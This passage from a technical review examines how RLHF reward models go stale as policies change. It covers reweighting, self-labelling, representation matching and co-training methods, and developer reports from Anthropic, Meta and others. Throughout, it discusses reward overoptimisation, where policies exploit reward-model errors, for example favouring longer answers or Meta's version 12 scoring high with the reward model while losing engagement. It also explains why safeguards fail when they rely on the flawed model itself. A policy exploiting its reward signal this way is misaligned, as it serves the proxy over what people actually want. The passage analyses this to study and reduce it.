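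The win rate showed no clear trend as the exponent $\eta$ increased. Without the mixture, it was 74.3% for $\eta = 0.001$, 70.0% for 0.003, 74.3% for 0.01 and 72.2% for 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. The experiments lack a control with $\eta = 0$, where the reward model is retrained on the same labels with equal weights. The retrained model might make slightly different errors from the first, so a policy that had learned to exploit the first model's errors would benefit less from them. This could improve training without any correction for the policy's movement.

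OCRM has a strong safeguard against confirming its own errors, because the reward model trains only on gold labels. In a two-dimensional illustration without flattening, Ackermann and colleagues found that the reward model's agreement with gold labels on the current policy's pairs improved after retraining. For language models, they report the policies' gold reward but not the reward models' agreement with gold labels. The experiments are good evidence that the whole procedure works on TL;DR, but they don't measure how much harm staleness does.

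### Weighting the DPO loss

*WPO* applies a similar idea without a reward model. It multiplies each pair's term in the offline DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities for both answers, so old pairs count more if the policy is still likely to generate them. The original formula doesn't divide by the initial policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this weighting is correct only if the initial policy was equally likely to generate every answer.

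In the length example, the pairs of lengths 4 and 7 make up 11% of the useful data without weights and should make up 69%. WPO's weights raise their share only to 36%, because these pairs were rare in the original data and WPO does not compensate for that.

WPO beats DPO in only three of six settings in Ackermann and colleagues' main results, though they describe its improvement as consistent. WPO's labels are all gold, so these results concern the harm from training a policy on old answers, not the harm from stale labels.

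### Labels from agreement among answers

Instead of reweighting old answers, a reward model can train on new ones if something other than the gold source supplies the labels. Lang and colleagues first train a reward model and a policy in the usual way. They then use the policy's answers to update the reward model and train a second policy from the fine-tuned starting point. In the variant called synthetic preference generation (SPG), the labels come from agreement among the answers:

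1. The trained policy writes ten answers to a prompt.
2. A small language model groups answers that mean the same thing.
3. If the largest group contains at least five answers, the one with the highest score from the old reward model becomes the winner, and a random answer from outside the group becomes the loser. Otherwise the code skips the prompt.
4. The reward model trains on these pairs and the original gold-labelled pairs.

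A second variant, unsupervised multi-view learning (UML), creates no labels. It trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what two answers to the same prompt have in common and discard the rest. This is an odd goal for a model that has to tell such answers apart, and only training on the gold-labelled pairs counteracts it.

The policy was LLaMA-7B. Lang and colleagues compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on the 805 AlpacaFarm instructions:

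| Method | Win rate, simulated annotators | Win rate, human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| UML | 49.1% | 56.5% |
| SPG | 50.2% | 57.4% |

With 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the human comparison alone doesn't establish an improvement.

Lang and colleagues tested the synthetic labels against gold labels from the simulated annotator. SPG's labels agreed with the annotator's on 59% of pairs. The old reward model's labels for random pairs from the trained policy agreed on 56%. This second figure directly measures how well a fixed reward model judges the policy it has trained, and it is barely above chance. Without the same figure for the initial policy, it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to staleness.

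Retraining a reward model purely on its own labels, which were 56% accurate, still led to a policy with a win rate of 48.9%. This was 2.1 points above PPO, compared with SPG's gain of 3.4 points. The labels contained no new gold information, so most of SPG's gain may come from the extra round of training rather than from the agreement check.

The check is SPG's main protection against confirming errors, but it fails when the policy has learned a bad habit that appears in most of its answers. Answers with the habit then form the largest group, and the reward model learns to prefer them. The check also favours prompts with a narrow range of acceptable answers. For example, it accepted a request for synonyms of "tenacious" and rejected one for a five-word sentence describing the writer's day. Creative prompts, where quality depends most on taste, therefore contribute few new pairs.

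Ackermann and colleagues found that SPG did worse than PPO in three of four settings, though they used their own implementation and a lower threshold of four matching answers. On TL;DR with Pythia 1B, SPG's standard deviation across seeds was 9.7 points, the largest of any method. Singhal and colleagues had similar trouble with policies that supplied their own silver labels.

### Matching new answers to old ones

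*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) avoids synthetic labels. Its method, DIAL, trains the reward model to represent old and new answers in the same way, so that what it learned from the old ones might carry over. DIAL adds two small output layers to a language model. The usual reward layer learns only from gold-labelled pairs. The second layer, a critic, estimates the Wasserstein distance between the representations of old and new answers, which is roughly the least movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The critic is trained to find differences between the two sets, and the language model is trained to remove them.

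To test DIAL on a changing policy, Wu and Choudhury trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO for 20 epochs. After each epoch, the policy answered every training prompt once, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these unlabelled answers. The prompts came from XSTest, a set of questions that a model should either answer or refuse, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama-3.1-8B judged whether the policy had complied, and that judgement determined the true reward.

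Across three seeds, the policy improved faster with DIAL than with a frozen reward model and did better on held-out prompts. The frozen reward model received no extra training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of matching the answers from that of more training. It also measured only the policy's true reward, not the reward model's agreement with gold on the policy's answers.

Wu and Choudhury measured agreement with gold labels in tests where the policy did not change. DIAL raised accuracy on Korean translations of legal-advice answers from 60% to 68%, using labels only for the English originals. A reward model trained on labelled Korean answers reached 69%. When transferring from short fragments of student essays to full essays, DIAL raised the rank correlation with human scores from 0.51 to 0.56, far below the 0.86 reached with labelled essays. Without new labels, the large shift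 from fragments to full essays was much harder to correct than the change of language.

Because DIAL creates no labels, the reward model cannot train on its own predictions. But DIAL can still match old answers to the wrong new ones. If the old answers have lengths 1 to 3 and the new ones 6 to 8, matching them in order makes the two sets look identical and preserves the false rule that longer is better. Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure and suggest using more varied unlabelled data to remedy it. They also prove a bound on the error for new answers, which grows with the distance between the two sets. That distance doesn't depend on which answer the gold labels favour, so it cannot detect a reversal in that preference.

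### Treating the later policy's answers as better

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, let each model produce training data for the other. The method assumes that if the policy has improved, its new answers are better than its old ones. Each iteration has these steps:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the policy trains with DPO on a pair of high- and low-scoring answers.
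2. The code keeps the checkpoint whose answers most often outscore the previous policy's. If even the best one wins less than 60% of comparisons, training stops.
3. The old and new policies answer a separate set of prompts, and the new policy's answer to each prompt counts as the winner.
4. The code discards pairs in which the reward model scores the new answer lower by more than a standard deviation.
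5. The reward model trains, from its original weights, on the remaining pairs and on pairs that it labelled itself.

Mutual-Taught raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.1% to 54.1% in two policy updates, while iterative DPO with a frozen reward model reached 47.2% in three. However, Mutual-Taught led by 38.4% to 33.6% after the first update, when both methods still used the original reward model. Checkpoint selection and a higher learning rate may explain that lead. In the second update, Mutual-Taught gained 15.7 points and iterative DPO gained 9.8, so the updated reward model may have added about six points.

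An ablation supports this estimate. When Shi and colleagues trained the reward model only on pairs it had labelled itself, the final policy scored 6.3 points lower, close to the result with a frozen reward model. The comparisons between old and new policies therefore seem to have mattered here. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, self-labelling alone produced most of the gain.

The assumption behind the labels fails under overoptimisation. Suppose the policy in the length example moves from length 5 to length 7 because the reward model favours length. The gold reward falls from 25 to 21, but the reward model scores the new answers higher. Checkpoint selection therefore accepts the new policy, the filter keeps the pairs, and retraining the reward model on them reinforces its bias towards longer answers. Both safeguards fail because they rely on the model whose errors they are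 supposed to catch. Shi and colleagues' proof that the method keeps improving assumes unbiased labels, so it does not cover this case.

In a run with four smaller iterations, the safeguards did work:

| Iteration | New policy's win rate according to the reward model | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

The 60% threshold would have rejected the fourth policy. But the reward model still preferred that policy's answers in most cases, even though the policy's benchmark score had dropped. If the policy had learned a more reliable way to raise its reward score, its win rate might have stayed above the threshold.

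Shi and colleagues also tested the reward models on answers from the final policy, using GPT-4 as an outside judge. For each of 2,000 prompts, the original and the twice-updated reward model each selected its highest-scoring answer from the same candidates. GPT-4 preferred the updated model's choice in 67.3% of cases and the original's in 12.2%, with ties in the rest.

Part of this improvement may have little to do with staleness. Mistral-7B, a policy that had not taken part in the earlier iterations, also reached a higher AlpacaEval 2 win rate when trained with the updated reward model (46.8%) than with the original (42.0%). Learning from the first policy's progress may therefore have made the reward model better in general, not only on that policy's answers.

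### Cheap checks in place of annotators

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a loop for image captions and image generation in which inexpensive automatic checks, instead of annotators, judge the policy's own candidates. These checks were the only kind of supervision in the paper that improved results in deployment. Unlike reweighting or self-labelling, they add information from outside the policy and reward model, so they can contradict the reward model when it is wrong. Because of this added information, the gain cannot be attributed to the policy's movement alone.

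The same work found that a reward model's rank on benchmarks did not predict how well it selected the best of several candidates. Shi and colleagues' updated reward model rose from 84.7 to 87.0 on RewardBench, which uses a fixed set of answers, and nearly all of that gain came from the reasoning category. Their GPT-4 test on the final policy's answers is therefore better evidence that the update improved the model's labelling.

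## Records of training with human annotators

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers rarely repeat a training run with a fixed reward model for comparison. Their reports mostly explain how often they collected new labels and why, and only a few include such a comparison.

### Collecting every label at the start

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and a reward model kept learning from their choices while the policy trained. New labels arrived fastest at the beginning. In the Atari games, the planned labelling rate fell to half its initial value after 5 million frames and to one-eleventh by the end of training, at 50 million frames.

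Christiano and colleagues tested a reward model trained only on labels from the start of training. The model learned only part of the true reward, and the policies trained with it did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to continue during training.

However, the labels in this test came from the tasks' known reward functions, not from people. The policies also started with random behaviour, so they probably changed more during training than a fine-tuned language model would.

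Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran the comparison with human labels. Their policy was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, and labellers picked the best of four texts. In the offline version, all the texts came from the initial policy. In the online version, labelling continued during PPO, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times on all the labels collected so far. Both versions used the same number of labels. Labellers from the same pool then chose between the resulting policies:

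| Task | Labels per version | Chose online | Chose offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a text in a positive tone | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continue a text descriptively | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarise Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarise news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for TL;DR.

Refreshing the reward model seems to have helped with summaries but not with style. Ziegler and colleagues suggest the lack of benefit for style may be because those tasks need very little data. A rule such as "happier is better" also stays true as the policy changes, like the noun-counting rule in the D2PO experiments. Ziegler's team also adjusted the KL penalty to keep the style policies near the initial model, which limited how stale a reward model could become.

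Each comparison of summaries covered 1,024 articles, but the result is still uncertain because the researchers had no estimate of how much results vary between training runs. On TL;DR, the online policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000, winning 40% of comparisons. If chance can produce a gap that large in favour of fewer labels, it could also account for much of the online version's lead. The similar result on news articles makes this less likely.

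Collecting new labels also didn't correct a fault in the labelling, so the refreshed reward model learned preferences the researchers didn't want. The online policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet labellers preferred their TL;DR summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The researchers hadn't told labellers to penalise copying, and the online set-up made quality control harder, so nobody caught the problem in time.

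### Old and new labels in equal numbers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic refreshed their reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. Crowdworkers chatted with the latest policies and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. The researchers added these choices to the existing data, trained new reward models, and then trained new policies against them, keeping each reward model fixed while a policy trained.

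The helpfulness data had three parts:

- 44,000 comparisons of answers from the initial model, a 52-billion-parameter language model.
- 52,000 comparisons collected with rejection sampling, in which an early reward model picked the best of several answers, usually 16.
- 22,000 comparisons from the weekly rounds, with answers from policies already trained on human feedback.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained on all three parts to those trained without the weekly labels. But the preferred policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore trained two more policies with identical settings, one using a reward model trained on the 44,000 initial comparisons and the other using a reward model trained on about 15,000 comparisons from each part. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed comparisons.

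This is the best comparison with human labels at this scale, because the gold-label budgets were equal and the first reward model was trained only on the initial model's answers. Only a third of the mixture came from the weekly rounds, so a full set of recent labels might have had a larger effect. However, the two policies trained on different prompts, and the researchers believe the crowdworkers probably improved over time, so the newer labels may have been more accurate as well as more relevant. The rejection-sampling data may also account for part of the gain, since it added better answers that didn't come from a newly trained policy.

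The final reward model agreed with human choices on 74% of held-out pairs from the initial model, 70% of those from rejection sampling and 67% of those from the weekly rounds. Staleness is an unlikely cause of this decline, because the reward model was trained on all three kinds of data. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better answers being harder to tell apart. A developer who saw the same drop in a fixed reward model's accuracy might wrongly blame staleness for all of it.

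They also isolated some of the overoptimisation not caused by the age of the labels. They split the older data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against one of them. The two models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the one used to train the policy gave higher scores. Both had learned from the same kinds of answer, so the gap must come from errors specific to one model. The test would not reveal errors that both models made on unfamiliar answers.

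### Weekly batches without a control

Meta collected far more labels for its Llama 2-Chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons between answers, in weekly batches. Meta's researchers used the growing data set to train better reward models and five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. They explain that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" if it is not trained on the new policy's answers, so they collected labels for the latest models' answers before each new round of tuning.

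Meta already had about 1.5 million public comparisons, mostly of text from sources other than its own models, but it paid for nearly as many new ones. This is good evidence that its researchers considered labels on their own models' answers valuable. It is unclear how much of that value came from the labels being recent, because Meta's labels also covered longer conversations, and the reward models were still improving with more data of any age.

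The researchers looked for overoptimisation by scoring the policies with a second, more general reward model trained on public data. They saw no divergence between the two reward models' scores and suggested that the repeated updates may have prevented it. No policy in the RLHF experiments was trained with a fixed reward model, so the suggestion remains untested.

Meta continued the practice with Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels available at the time but used only the latest batches for DPO. The choice of data for the reward model fits the AlpacaFarm experiments, where a reward model trained on labels pooled from all rounds did best.

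The annotators' prompts also became more complex as Llama 3 improved. By the last round, the prompts, the policy, the reward model and the amount of data had all changed, so the improvement between rounds cannot be attributed to refreshing. These reports show that developers saw the problem in large models and spent money to reduce it. To measure the size of the problem, they would have needed to train another policy with the same number of labels, all on the initial policy's answers.

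| Work | Refresh interval | Human labels | Run with a fixed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Continuous | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | Yes, but with synthetic labels |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 19 retrainings during PPO | Up to 60,000 per policy | Yes, with as many human labels |
| Bai and colleagues | About a week | 118,000 on helpfulness, 22,000 of them from the weekly rounds | Yes, including one with equal data |
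| *Llama 2* | Weekly batches of labels, five policy versions | 1.4 million | No |

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed roughly one version a month between January 2024 and April 2025. After each release, annotators judged which of two answers was more engaging. The researchers then trained new reward models on the updated data and used them to train the next policy, at first with online DPO and later with a variant of GRPO.

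Nie and colleagues compare this process to climbing a hill whose shape is known only near the places already visited. New labels show the shape around the current policy, and each round of training should be a step short enough to stay within that area. The team tested new versions by giving them to randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement.

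Version 12 was the exception. The reward model scored version 12's answers higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from real users, compared with the usual 50% to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. With real users, one measure of engagement barely changed and the other fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable.

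Refreshing the reward model between versions therefore did not prevent overoptimisation within a single round. The researchers now aim for a win rate of about 60% according to the reward model and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The 60% threshold in Shi and colleagues' Mutual-Taught is only a minimum, so version 12 would have passed it. The next three versions stayed within Meta's limits and raised engagement again. These results are encouraging, but the limits are based on only one clear failure and a few successes.

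Other developers rely on labels that already exist. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver, describes a reward model trained on human preference data from an earlier report. Its account of the RLHF stage does not mention updating the reward model. The developers chose a strong KL penalty for stability, which should also limit staleness. They combined RLHF with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, because running RLHF afterwards had slightly weakened the model's reasoning.

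*Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the policy's new answers throughout training. The recipe has a general rule against new annotation, so the developers used an existing reward model and collected no new human labels. They took their prompts from the data set that Bai and colleagues released but did not use its answers or preference labels for this training. They also penalise long answers, which protects against one known bias of reward models but not against unanticipated errors.

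Three reports are too few to establish what most laboratories do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says in general terms that repeated updates to preference data and reward models are normal in production, but it gives no refresh intervals. The developers in the three reports differed most clearly in their access to new labels. Meta had annotators and a popular product that supplied new conversations every day, while the Rufus-Air developers had ruled out new annotation from the start.

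### The time and price of human labels

Labels were cheap when the task was comparing short clips. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues needed three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation.

Annotators for Meta's Llama 2 data had to compare two answers in the context of a conversation, and the answers averaged 234 tokens. Assuming one minute per comparison, which is probably too low, 1.4 million comparisons would take about 23,600 hours, or 12 years of full-time work for one person. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls repeated rounds of human labelling effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming".

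The delay in getting human labels matters as well as their price. Each PPO update of the largest Llama 2 policy took about 330 seconds, and a run had 200 to 400 updates, so it lasted 18 to 37 hours. Refreshing the reward model after every update, as in the most frequent simulated schedules, would have given annotators five and a half minutes to finish each batch. With weekly labels, a whole PPO run could start and finish before the next batch arrived.

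Ziegler and colleagues tried to keep labelling at the same pace as training. Their system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers and paused the policy whenever the labels fell behind schedule. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole process, and by the time the system identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have trained on that person's answers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of game situations. Progress on a robot task was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the schedule.

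Ziegler and colleagues recommended working in batches instead, with the reward model frozen between them. Annotators can then take days over a batch, and developers can check the labels before using them. Anthropic and Meta later worked in much the same way. The best length for each round is still unclear. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two such rounds for agents that build towers on request, starting with 55,000 recorded interactions. It leaves the question of how best to alternate training with new feedback to further research.
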